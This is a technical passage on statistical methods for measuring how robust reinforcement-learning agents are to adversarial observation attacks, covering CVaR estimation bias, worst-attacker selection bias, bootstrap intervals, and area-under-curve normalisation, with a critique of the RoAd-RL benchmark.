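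In the simplest case, no episode falls below the threshold. If all 450 episodes reach 3,000, the chance of a lower return is below 0.67% with 95% confidence. Even if every episode below 3,000 scored 0, the CVaR at 0.05 would be at least 2,600. This gives the same 400-point tolerance as before with 450 episodes instead of thousands. With 120 episodes that all reach 3,000, the guaranteed CVaR is only about 1,500. The threshold has to come from a task requirement or a separate pilot sample, because choosing it after seeing the test data invalidates the guarantee.

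### Why the plug-in CVaR is too high on average

The usual estimate of CVaR, called the plug-in estimate, applies the CVaR formula to the sample as if it were the whole distribution. For returns, it uses the threshold that gives the highest value on that sample. The true best threshold would give the right value on average, but the sample's best threshold gives a value at least as high, and usually higher. On average, the estimate is therefore too optimistic, overstating CVaR for returns and understating it for losses.

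The bias can be large. Agent A from the earlier examples gets a return of −500 with probability 0.05 and 100 otherwise, so its true CVaR at 0.05 is −500.

| Episodes in the sample | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate of CVaR at 0.05 | −285 | −397 | −467 |

If fewer than 5% of the sampled episodes are bad, good episodes fill the rest of the tail and raise the estimate. If more than 5% are bad, the estimate stays at −500. Sampling error therefore makes the estimate too high on average.

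The bias is this large because agent A's returns jump from −500 to 100 exactly at the tail level. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (Bartl and Eckstein, 2024) shows that the usual normal approximation for the estimate can fail at such a jump. With a smooth distribution, the error includes an extra term of order L/n, where L measures how steeply returns rise across percentiles near the tail level. Attacked agents often have clustered returns, so an evaluator should check whether α falls near the edge of a cluster. Agent J has almost no bias at α = 0.05 because its failures take up only a fifth of the tail and the threshold is 3,000 in nearly every sample.

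*Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) also finds that plug-in estimates typically understate risk in financial data, especially with small samples and heavy tails. It proposes a correction based on resampling. Bartl and Eckstein instead split the sample into blocks, estimate CVaR in each, and pull the overall estimate back if it lies too far from the middle of the block estimates. In a million simulated samples of 3,250 heavy-tailed losses each, 13,637 plug-in estimates were off by more than 1, compared with 1,568 of theirs. Their method makes wild estimates rarer but doesn't solve the problem of small samples. With their published constants, which they believe they could improve, their guarantee at α = 0.05 requires at least about 100,000 observations.

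### Why the worst attacker looks too strong

Choosing the lowest of many averages produces a bias in the other direction. Suppose 432 equally strong attackers each reduce the agent's true mean return to 2,000. If the evaluator runs 50 episodes against each attacker and returns have a standard deviation of 700, each average has a standard error of 99. The lowest of the 432 averages is typically three standard errors below the true mean, at about 1,700. CVaR over the worst 5% of attackers is also too low, at about 1,800.

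The evaluator can correct this by running the chosen attacker again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new average, which would be close to 2,000 in this example. The new average is unbiased for that attacker, but it tends to lie slightly above the true minimum because noise may have led the evaluator to pick the wrong one. Rerunning the ten worst attackers reduces that risk, but picking the lowest of their new averages introduces selection bias again, so the attacker finally chosen needs another set of fresh episodes.

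Real attackers differ in strength, which reduces the bias, and running more episodes reduces it further. On HalfCheetah, Advis's returns had a standard deviation of 729 over 1,000 episodes against its strongest PA-AD attacker. An ordinary average would have a standard error of 23, and choosing the lowest of 2,328 averages could lower the result by up to about 80 points, which is roughly Advis's lead over Radial on this task.

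### Minima from unequal searches

Adding an episode or an attacker to a search can lower the minimum return but never raise it. If an agent's returns follow a normal distribution with mean 3,000 and standard deviation 500, the same agent has an expected minimum of about 1,875 over 50 episodes and 1,380 over 1,000. A larger sample brings a CVaR estimate closer to the true CVaR, which is fixed, whereas the minimum keeps falling until it reaches the lowest possible return.

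Two minima are therefore comparable only if the searches were equally large. When they were not, an evaluator can work out what the larger search would have found at the size of the smaller one. Let z₁ ≤ … ≤ zₙ be the sorted results of the larger search. The expected minimum of m results drawn from them at random is

Σ zᵢ · C(n − i, m − 1) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, and the factor after zᵢ is the probability that zᵢ is the lowest of those drawn. Suppose an agent earns 100 against one of 432 attackers and 2,000 against all the others. Its minimum is 100, but the expected minimum over 20 random attackers is 1,912, because the draw includes the dangerous one less than 5% of the time. A paper that tests 20 attackers would probably call this agent robust. The formula assumes that the smaller search picks attackers at random. It does not describe one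 in which each attempt builds on the last.

### Confidence intervals

An interval for the worst-percentile return needs no assumption about how deep the tail is. The number of episodes below the true 5th percentile follows a binomial distribution, so with 120 independent episodes, that percentile lies between the second-lowest and twelfth-lowest returns with about 97% probability. If these two returns are far apart, the estimate of the percentile is imprecise.

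For CVaR, the common choice is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data and measures how much the estimate varies. If the claim concerns a training algorithm rather than one agent, the bootstrap has to keep episodes from the same training run together:

1. Draw as many runs as there are in the data, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all episodes of each drawn run, once for every time it was drawn.
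3. Compute the tail measure from these episodes.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.

Chan and colleagues resample whole runs in this way for their metrics across runs, though their intervals are for an algorithm's average rank over several tasks. They had only five runs for each Atari game.

Resampling single episodes instead of whole runs can make the interval far too narrow. Suppose three runs produce three agents, and each plays 1,000 episodes. Two agents always get a return of 3,000, while the third gets 0 in 15% of its episodes and 3,000 in the rest. Failures make up 5% of all episodes, so the pooled CVaR at 0.05 is 0. Resampling the 3,000 episodes gives an interval from 0 to about 470. Resampling runs leaves out the faulty agent 30% of the time, which gives a CVaR of 3,000, so the interval runs from 0 to 3,000. The wider interval better reflects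 the uncertainty, because three runs are too few to tell whether the algorithm produces a faulty agent one time in three or one time in thirty.

Three runs, the number Andam and colleagues used, also give little information about the tail across runs. With three values, CVaR at any α up to one third is the worst value. There is a 73% chance that none of the three runs belongs to the worst tenth of the agents the algorithm produces. Even the true median agent lies between the worst and the best of three runs only 75% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one agent from the worst tenth. These limits depend on the number of runs, so adding episodes to each run does not help.

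#### When the bootstrap fails

A bootstrap resample cannot contain a return lower than the lowest one observed, and about 63% of resamples include that lowest return. The bootstrap distribution of the minimum therefore has a spike at its lower end. The same is true of CVaR's bootstrap distribution when αn is 1 or less, because the CVaR estimate is then the minimum.

The problem can reverse a comparison. If agent K collects 2,700 in every episode, its CVaR at 0.05 is 300 points higher than agent J's. But in the 30% of evaluations in which agent J never fails, J leads by exactly 300 points in every resample, so the interval has zero width and J is wrongly ranked above K.

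Coelho describes the same mechanism in the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare forecasts. When few large losses occur, the test tends to favour the less cautious forecast, regardless of which is better. For seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one. A bootstrap-t, which divides each resampled difference by its own standard error, largely avoided such errors in simulations, but it can't help when the sample contains no failures. Coelho proves that a valid test then has almost no power to declare the less cautious forecast better if the expected number of large losses is small. For agent J, the evaluator can still use the fixed-threshold guarantee, but after 120 perfect episodes this is about 1,500, which does not put J ahead of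 agent K.

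## How is performance across attack budgets turned into one number?

The ranking of agents can change with the attack budget, so some researchers measure performance at several budgets, plot the results as a robustness curve and report the area under the curve (AUC). Dividing this area by the width of the budget range gives the average performance over that range. This average depends on the range chosen, the spacing of the budgets and any further normalisation.

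### The robustness curve

The curve comes from research on image classifiers. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define it as a classifier's adversarial loss, viewed as a function of the budget:

L_ε(f) = P( there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ).

L_ε is the probability that an attacker can make classifier f mislabel a random image x, with true label y, by changing x by at most ε. At ε = 0, it equals the ordinary error rate. Many later papers plot accuracy under attack, 1 − L_ε, so their curves fall rather than rise as ε grows.

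Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show why one budget isn't enough. They tested four robustly trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These are the accuracies, with the average that the trapezoidal rule (explained below) gives for the range from 1/255 to 8/255:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Area ÷ range |
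| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Robust loss | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Maximum margin in two norms | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget and last at the largest. Risse and colleagues checked 22 recent conference papers and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. They also prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, there is a pair of classifiers whose ranking on one set is reversed on the other.

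The true accuracy curve can never rise as the attack budget grows. Every image within 0.01 of the original is also within 0.02 of it, so an attacker with the larger budget can do everything the smaller budget allows.

The choice of norm also affects the curve. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the ε axis, but for other classifiers it can also change the curve's shape. At the same ε, the ℓ∞ norm permits every change that the ℓ₂ norm permits, and more. Mohan and colleagues use ℓ∞ for agents with discrete actions and ℓ₂ for agents with continuous ones, so the same budget is a harder test for the discrete agents. In their LunarLander task, where the agent observes eight numbers, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change all eight by 0.05, which is an ℓ₂ change of 0.14.

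### Why a measured return curve can rise

An agent's true curve gives, for each attack budget ε, the lowest expected return that any permitted attack can cause. The curve can't rise as ε grows, because a larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does. But *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) points out that finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general, and that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The paper describes two substitutes. One uses certified bounds on the network's output to compute a lower bound on the worst-case return. The other approximates the worst case by searching greedily for bad actions, in time proportional to the number of steps.

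Most evaluators run an actual attack instead. Apart from sampling noise, the curve they measure lies on or above the true one, and the gap can vary with ε. If the attack works less well at a larger budget, the measured return rises.

The return can also rise with the attack budget when the attack is designed to do something other than lower the return. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tests attacks meant to make simulated robots violate safety limits. On the task DroneRun, the mean return under attack rose from 829.0 to 963.9 as the budget grew, while the safety cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. The higher returns would increase the area under the return curve, which would be read as an improvement.

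Plotting the cost instead doesn't always fix the problem. On DroneCircle, the cost per step rose from 0.092 at ε = 0.01 to 0.264 at ε = 0.20. The share of episodes that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%, and these shorter episodes reduced the total cost at the larger budgets. The paper plots this task only up to ε = 0.05, the range in which total cost still increases.

An evaluator can remove such rises by replacing each return with the lowest return found at that budget or any smaller budget, since an attack allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02. Measured returns of 100, 60 and 75 then become 100, 60 and 60. The evaluator should then use fresh episodes to rerun the attack that produced the return of 60, as when choosing the worst attacker.

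### From the curve to an area

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose an attack, a norm and a largest budget ε_max.
2. Choose a grid of budgets 0 = ε₀ < ε₁ < … < ε_K = ε_max.
3. Run the attack at every budget, adjusting its settings to that budget, and record the mean return R(ε_k).
4. Join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the area underneath. This is the trapezoidal rule: AUC = Σ (ε_(k+1) − ε_k) · [R(ε_k) + R(ε_(k+1))]/2.
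5. Divide by ε_max, which turns the area back into a return.

Suppose two agents, L and M, have the following mean returns on the grid that Mohan and colleagues use:

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | Plain average | Area ÷ range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight in the area | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% | | |
| Agent L | 100 | 98 | 95 | 60 | 20 | 74.6 | 62.8 |
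| Agent M | 80 | 80 | 79 | 75 | 60 | 74.8 | 72.8 |

The trapezoidal rule weights each budget by half the distance between its two neighbours, divided by the full range of budgets. For 0.025, half the distance is (0.05 − 0.01)/2 = 0.02, so its weight is 0.02/0.05 = 40%. Each endpoint uses half the distance to its only neighbour. The plain averages are almost equal because three of the five budgets lie in the lowest fifth of the range, where agent L does best. The trapezoidal rule gives these closely spaced budgets less weight, which puts agent M ten points ahead.

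#### Choosing the range

The largest budget needs a justification, because extending the range gives more weight to strong attacks. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2021) uses two limits for CIFAR-10. Beyond 16/255 a person begins to see the perturbation, and beyond 30/255 they can no longer recognise the image. Joint angles have no such visual limit, so for a robot, a better maximum seems to be the largest error that its sensors could plausibly produce or that its other safeguards would fail to detect.

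Very large budgets can also distort the curve. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) note that strongly perturbed images saturate and accuracy then drifts towards chance, so some of their CIFAR-10 curves rise again at the largest budgets.

#### Choosing the grid

The trapezoidal rule assumes a straight line between neighbouring budgets. Half of the range in the example lies between 0.025 and 0.05, where agent L drops from 60 to 20 with no measurements in between. The drop could happen just after 0.025 or just before 0.05. If we assume only that the curves never rise, agent L's average lies between 47.3 and 78.3 and agent M's between 68.4 and 77.2. The measurements therefore don't prove that agent M has the larger area, although it probably does.

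An extra measurement at 0.0375 would narrow agent L's range far more than one at 0.0075, where its curve is almost flat. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, also advise a finer grid wherever the curve has visible bumps. In their tests on an image classifier, the area became stable once the ℓ₂ spacing fell below 0.2, and they recommend a spacing of 0.1 or less. Those figures apply to their images and norm, but halving the spacing to see whether the area changes is a check that works for agents too.

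### The distribution of budgets behind the average

McCoppin and colleagues start from a general definition of robustness as expected performance over possible perturbations. For an agent, it reads

E[R(ε)] = ∫ R(ε) p(ε) dε,

where p(ε) is the probability density of the budget. If every budget from 0 to ε_max is equally likely, then p(ε) = 1/ε_max and the integral is the area divided by the range. Agent M's 72.8 is thus its expected return when someone draws the budget uniformly between 0 and 0.05 and attacks with it.

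Few real attackers behave like that. An opponent who faces no extra cost or risk of detection would use the whole budget every time, in which case only the returns at 0.05 matter, and agent M leads by 60 to 20. If most episodes involve no attack at all, the clean return matters more. Other distributions simply change the weights:

| Assumed budget | Agent L | Agent M | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
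| Always 0.05 | 20 | 60 | M |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.05 | 62.8 | 72.8 | M |
| Density falling in a straight line to zero at 0.05 | 77.6 | 76.3 | L |
| 0 in 90% of episodes, otherwise uniform | 96.3 | 79.3 | L |

In the third row, the weights on the five budgets are about 10, 18, 29, 35 and 8%. In the last row, agent L is ahead when fewer than two-thirds of episodes are attacked.

The uniform distribution is a convention for cases where nobody knows how strong attacks will be. It also depends on the scale, because a distribution that is uniform over ε is not uniform over ε² or log ε, and nothing about an agent's sensors makes one of these scales the natural one.

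If one agent's curve is above the other's at every budget, the choice of weights doesn't affect which agent scores higher. Andam and colleagues report that under Robust SARSA attacks, their method Advis beat SA-Reg and Radial at all three budgets they tested on each task. However, none of those budgets was below 0.05, and in their main comparison SA-Reg had a higher clean return than Advis on all three tasks. If both tests used the same agents, the curves of Advis and SA-Reg cross somewhere below 0.05, and putting most of the weight on very small budgets would favour SA-Reg.

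Weights can also depend on the agent's performance instead of the budget. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for a range of environments. Its score changes with a parameter k, from the plain mean at k = 0 to approximately the mean of the worst 10% of trajectories at k = 21. If a robustness curve never rises, the agent performs worst at the largest budgets, so the average over the worst half of the budgets is the average from 0.025 to 0.05. This is 40 for agent L and 67.5 for agent M.

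### What to divide by

An average return of 62.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the task, and returns on different tasks have different scales. Most authors therefore divide returns by a reference value, but they disagree about which one to use.

Kunhardt and colleagues divide by the model's own clean score:

R_norm = [1/ε_max] · ∫ R(ε) dε / R(0).

This measure is the share of clean performance that survives on average, and it was designed to compare classifiers that start from different accuracies. It was assumed not to exceed 1, because a higher value would mean that the attack had helped. Mohan and colleagues, however, allow for values above 1 and obtain some.

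Mohan and colleagues divide the area of the attacked run by the area of a clean run over the same grid. If the clean return is the same at every grid point, as it should be apart from noise, this gives the same result as the formula of Kunhardt and colleagues. For a randomised policy, the area of the clean run is a less noisy denominator than the clean return at ε = 0, because it averages 600 episodes instead of 120.

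The two formulas give different scores when the agent has a defence that filters its observations. Mohan and colleagues apparently use the undefended agent as the reference. Suppose a filter reduces the clean return from 100 to 50, and the agent still collects 50 at every attack budget. Dividing by the defended agent's clean return gives 1.0, which leaves out the return lost to the filter, while dividing by the undefended agent's gives 0.5.

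A third option is to divide scores by a fixed constant. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that learn an internal model of their environment from camera images. It divides their scores by 1,000 on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, and by 1 on the robot-arm tasks of MetaWorld, where the score is a success rate. The paper calls the result "clean-normalized", but the formula doesn't use any agent's clean score. Two of the agents, Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro, have average clean scores of 943 and 859 on the Control Suite. An attack with no effect would therefore give them normalized scores of 0.94 and 0.86, whereas dividing by their own clean scores would give 1 for both.

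If the highest possible return in the example is 100, the normalised areas are:

| Reference value | Agent L | Agent M | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own clean return | 0.628 | 0.910 | 0.282 |
| Fixed constant of 100 | 0.628 | 0.728 | 0.100 |

Agent M ranks higher in both rows, but its lead is almost three times as large when each agent's own clean return is the reference. That version measures how much of its performance an agent keeps, and doesn't account for agent M's lower clean return. Using a fixed constant keeps the agents in the same order as the original areas and measures how much return an agent gets. That is usually what matters when choosing an agent to use, so the fixed constant seems the better default, with the clean return reported next to it.

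Dividing by the clean return also fails when that return is near zero or negative. *WMAttack* (2026), which searches automatically for strong attacks, avoids division by zero by dividing the lost return by |clean return| + 1. The added 1 is negligible when the clean return is 1,000. But on a task scored from 0 to 1, an agent that falls from perfect success to complete failure would have a measured loss of only 1/(1 + 1), or half.

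The abbreviation nAUC can refer to different formulas, not all of which measure robustness. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for the normalised area under the learning curve, which has training steps instead of attack budgets on the horizontal axis. This area measures how fast an algorithm learns and involves no attack.

### Subtracting what a random agent would get

Kunhardt and colleagues warn that dividing by clean accuracy misleads when classifiers have different chance levels. Guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes and 50% of the time with two, so a two-class model that an attack reduces to guessing still keeps at least half of its clean accuracy.

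Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, measure only the area between the classifier's curve and the constant accuracy of a naive classifier. They call it the accuracy-robustness area (ARA). It has no preset ε_max, because the region ends where the curve meets the naive baseline. If the curve falls in a roughly straight line, the region is a triangle and

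ARA ≈ ½ · S · (A − N),

where A is the clean accuracy, N is the naive accuracy and S is the budget at which the curve reaches N. Their CIFAR-10 comparison shows how this trades accuracy against endurance:

| Network | Clean accuracy | S | Triangle estimate | ARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 90.9% | 0.03 | 0.0121 | 0.0124 |
| ResNet-44 by Woods and colleagues | 68.4% | 0.07 | 0.0204 | 0.0197 |

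The network that is less accurate without an attack gets the higher ARA because it withstands attacks more than twice as large. It becomes the more accurate of the two only at budgets above about 0.013, and Woods and colleagues describe changes of that size as generally indistinguishable to the eye.

The natural baseline is the return of a random policy. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses it to normalize returns before averaging them over tasks. The normalized score is (Z − Z₀)/(Z₁ − Z₀), where Z is the agent's return, Z₀ that of a random policy and Z₁ that of an ordinarily trained one. Unlike a plain ratio of returns, this score doesn't change if a constant is added to every return. An agent that beats the ordinarily trained one scores above 1, although the paper gives the range as 0 to 1.

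If a random policy collects 20 in the example, agent L reaches this baseline at ε = 0.05, and the area between its curve and the baseline is (62.8 − 20) × 0.05 = 2.14. Agent M still collects 60 at that budget, so the evaluator has to test larger budgets to complete its area. Agents can also score well below a random policy, for instance by walking in the wrong direction, so the evaluator has to decide whether to stop at the baseline, as S does, or subtract the area below it.

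### Counting only usable performance

Performance far above chance may still be useless. A mail-sorting system that misreads more than 5% of addresses may cost more than it saves, in an example from McCoppin and colleagues. Their measure, expected viable performance (EVP), therefore sets a threshold τ and counts the area only up to the budget at which performance first drops below it:

EVP(τ) = ∫₀^D R(ε) dε, where D is the smallest ε with R(ε) < τ.

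Unlike the ARA, it counts the full height of the curve within that range. Dividing by 0.05 again, and assuming straight lines between the measured points, the example gives:

| Threshold τ | Agent L: D | Agent L: EVP | Agent M: D | Agent M: EVP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 0.021 | 37.2 | 0.033 | 51.1 |
| 78 | 0.017 | 32.2 | 0.014 | 21.8 |
| 85 | 0.014 | 27.3 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 78 reverses the order, because agent M never earns much more than 78. McCoppin and colleagues find the same pattern in real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network has the highest EVP if the threshold is above about 95% accuracy. Between 85% and 95%, a network trained against small perturbations has the highest EVP, and at lower thresholds, training against larger perturbations works best.

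The threshold τ makes the measure sensitive to how closely the tested attack budgets are spaced. McCoppin and colleagues set every measured value below τ to zero and then apply the trapezoidal rule. For τ = 70, this gives 33.8 for agent L and 57.8 for agent M. Ending the area at the estimated point where the curve crosses τ gives 37.2 and 51.1 instead. The two methods agree when the budgets are finely spaced.

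EVP suits tasks with a known pass mark, such as a minimum speed for a delivery robot. Without one, τ is another adjustable parameter that can affect the ranking. For classifiers, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default based on the number of classes (25% accuracy for ten classes), but returns have no equivalent.

### Integrating CVaR instead of the mean

An area built from mean returns hides rare failures at every budget. Replacing each mean with a CVaR over the episodes at that budget fixes this:

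AUC_CVaR = [1/ε_max] · ∫ CVaR_α(Z_ε) dε,

where Z_ε is the return of a random episode at budget ε. Suppose agent L's return is the same in every episode at a given budget, while agent M collects either 80 or nothing. Agent M's means then imply the following failure rates, and its CVaR at α = 0.10 falls much faster than its mean:

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | Area ÷ range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
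| Agent M, share of failures | 0 | 0 | 1.25% | 6.25% | 25% | |
| Agent M, mean | 80 | 80 | 79 | 75 | 60 | 72.8 |
| Agent M, CVaR | 80 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 38.0 |
| Agent L, mean and CVaR | 100 | 98 | 95 | 60 | 20 | 62.8 |

Agent M has the larger area under the mean curve, but agent L has the larger area under the CVaR curve. The CVaR curve also shows when rare failures become a problem. Agent M's mean return hardly changes up to ε = 0.025, but by then its CVaR has fallen by more than half.

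CVaR curves often need a finer grid than mean curves. If agent M's failure rate rises linearly between attack budgets of 0.025 and 0.05, it passes 10% at a budget of 0.03, and the CVaR is zero from there on. The trapezoidal rule spreads the fall in CVaR over the whole interval, which inflates the area from 32 to 38.

#### A tail at each budget or one tail for all

Pooling the episodes from all budgets and taking a single CVaR gives a different number from the area. If the budget is uniform, agent M fails in 9% of all episodes, so its pooled CVaR at 0.10 is 8. Agent L's is 24, the average over its worst tenth of episodes, which come from budgets between 0.045 and 0.05. As with pooling over attackers, the pooled figure cannot exceed the average of the separate CVaRs, provided both weight the budgets in the same way. Pooling is appropriate when the attack strength changes from one episode to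 the next, and the area is appropriate when the strength is unknown but fixed and the evaluator wants the expected tail result.

#### A precedent with physical parameters

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) integrate a tail measure, the worst-percentile return rather than CVaR, to compute a score called Robust-AUC. They vary a physical property of the robot or its surroundings without changing the agent's observations. For each property, they choose 20 values, run 100 episodes at each and take the 10th-percentile return. They then divide the area under the curve of these returns by the range of the property's values.

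The uniform distribution has a large effect here. In one task, the agent swings up a pole and balances it on a cart. It trains with a pole mass of 0.1 but is tested on masses from 0.1 to 10, so the average test pole is about fifty times as heavy as the training pole. The best method's Robust-AUC, 193 out of a possible 1,000, therefore mainly reflects performance with poles far heavier than the training pole. For other properties, the training value lies inside the test range, so the curve can rise towards that value and then fall. The area is still an average, but the horizontal axis no longer measures the strength of a disturbance.

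The 100 episodes come from five training runs with 20 episodes each. If one of the five agents fails in every episode, the 10th-percentile return is one of its failures, however well the other four do. The measure therefore reflects both unlucky episodes and unlucky training runs.

#### The cost of a tail at every budget

Combining budgets only partly makes up for the small number of episodes in each tail. If the CVaR estimates at the five budgets are independent and equally noisy, the area computed with trapezoidal weights has about half the standard error of a single estimate. Combining budgets doesn't reduce the bias of the usual CVaR estimate, because that bias is upward at every budget.

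A CVaR over attackers takes much more compute, because the evaluator has to repeat the whole search at every budget. Andam and colleagues needed 8,292 CPU-hours per task for a single budget, so the four non-zero budgets of the example grid would take about 33,000 CPU-hours per task.

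## When does the area under the curve mislead?

The area under the robustness curve depends on the agent and on the evaluator's choice of reference return, largest budget and quantity on the vertical axis. A poor choice can give a weak agent a high score, or give a perfect score to an agent that ignores its observations. Both seem to happen in the benchmark that Mohan and colleagues ran with their RoAd-RL library.

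### The RoAd-RL benchmark

The benchmark has six agents, one for each combination of three training algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) and two tasks. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines and observes eight numbers, such as the spacecraft's position and speed. In Highway, the agent drives through traffic and observes 25 numbers about its own car and nearby cars.

Each agent faced four attack conditions: FGSM, PGD, JSMA and no attack. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes only the most influential numbers in the observation, by default two per iteration. Each agent was also tested under eight defence conditions: no defence, and seven filters that alter the observation before the policy receives it. That makes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. Each configuration ran at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed. This gives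 120 episodes per budget, 600 per configuration and 115,200 in total.

These are the results without a defence. The best training return is the highest average over 200 consecutive training episodes. The other columns are normalised areas, where 1 means the same average return as in the agent's clean run.

| Task and agent | Best training return | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
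| LunarLander, DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 19.1 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 28.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 163.5 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations, and median smoothing takes the median of the last five. The Gaussian filter adds a little random noise, and feature squeezing rounds each number to one of 16 levels. Outlier clipping cuts off unusual values, while the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked clean. Under PGD, the areas with these filters are:

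| Task and agent | None | Temporal | Median | Gaussian | Squeezing | Clipping | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.426 | 1.884 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
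| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Temporal smoothing helps SAC on LunarLander, but on Highway it roughly halves SAC's return under all three attacks, although the attacks alone do not lower the return there. Mohan and colleagues still conclude that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance".

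The paper reports 126 of the 192 areas. It leaves out the 48 configurations without an attack and the 18 that pair an attack with the seventh filter, which rescales and clips observations. It also doesn't report the evaluation's clean returns, the returns at each budget, any error bars or the tail measures that the library can compute.

### A weak agent with a high score

Taken literally, the results mean that the undefended PPO agent on LunarLander performs 28 to 47% better under attack, which would make it the most robust agent in the benchmark. With outlier clipping, the same agent scores about −16.6 under FGSM.

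Mohan and colleagues warn against reading the high scores as robustness. They describe the agent as close to a random baseline and suggest that small perturbations sometimes act as helpful noise before performance collapses at larger budgets. The agent's best training return of 122.5 does not necessarily contradict this description, because it is a peak during training, while the denominator of the score comes from a separate clean evaluation.

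The other LunarLander agents allow a rough estimate of that denominator. If the clean returns of DQN and SAC were close to their best training returns, both agents averaged about −120 to −250 with outlier clipping. If PPO was in the same range, its score of −16.6 implies a clean return of 7 to 15 points. The same calculation for the detector gives 15 to 47. A clean return of 122.5 would mean that PPO averaged about −2,000 with clipping, far below the other two agents.

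With a clean return of 15, a score of 1.28 means an average return of about 19, a gain of four points. A safe landing in LunarLander adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100, so four points is very little. If returns have a standard deviation of 100 between episodes, the area has a standard error of about five points before normalisation, and the gain could easily be noise. The three high scores aren't independent evidence, because they share a denominator and a clean return that was low by chance would raise all of them.

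An agent can also score above 1 even if its return collapses within the tested range. For example, an agent with returns of 15, 25, 35 and 35 at the first four budgets and −20 at the largest has a normalised area of 1.28.

### Adding a constant to every return

Suppose an agent has a clean return of 10 and an average return of −20 under attack. The ratio is −2. Now suppose the task's designer awards 100 extra points per episode, whatever the agent does. The agent behaves exactly as before and the attack still costs it 30 points, but the ratio becomes 80/110, or 0.73. In general, a constant c turns the ratio into

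(R_attack + c) / (R_clean + c),

which approaches 1 as c grows.

Adding a constant to every return can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose the agent above is N, and a second agent, P, has a clean return of 200 and an attacked return of 100. P ranks first with a ratio of 0.50, compared with N's −2. With 100 points added to every return, P's ratio is 200/300, or 0.67, and N ranks first with 0.73.

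When the clean return is negative, stronger attacks raise the ratio of attacked return to clean return. For example, an attack that lowers the return from −50 to −100 gives a ratio of 2.

The zero point of a reward function is often arbitrary, but it affects the fraction of return an agent keeps under attack. Hopper, for example, gives a bonus for staying upright. Suppose an agent earns the full 1,000-point bonus with or without an attack, and its total return is 3,000 without an attack and 1,500 with one. It keeps half of its return. Without the bonus, the returns would be 2,000 and 500, and it would keep a quarter.

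A negative ratio therefore shows only that the clean and attacked averages have opposite signs. Mohan and colleagues interpret values below 0 as cases where the defence alone does more harm than any attack. But Highway SAC with the detector also fits that description, and its score under PGD is positive (0.17).

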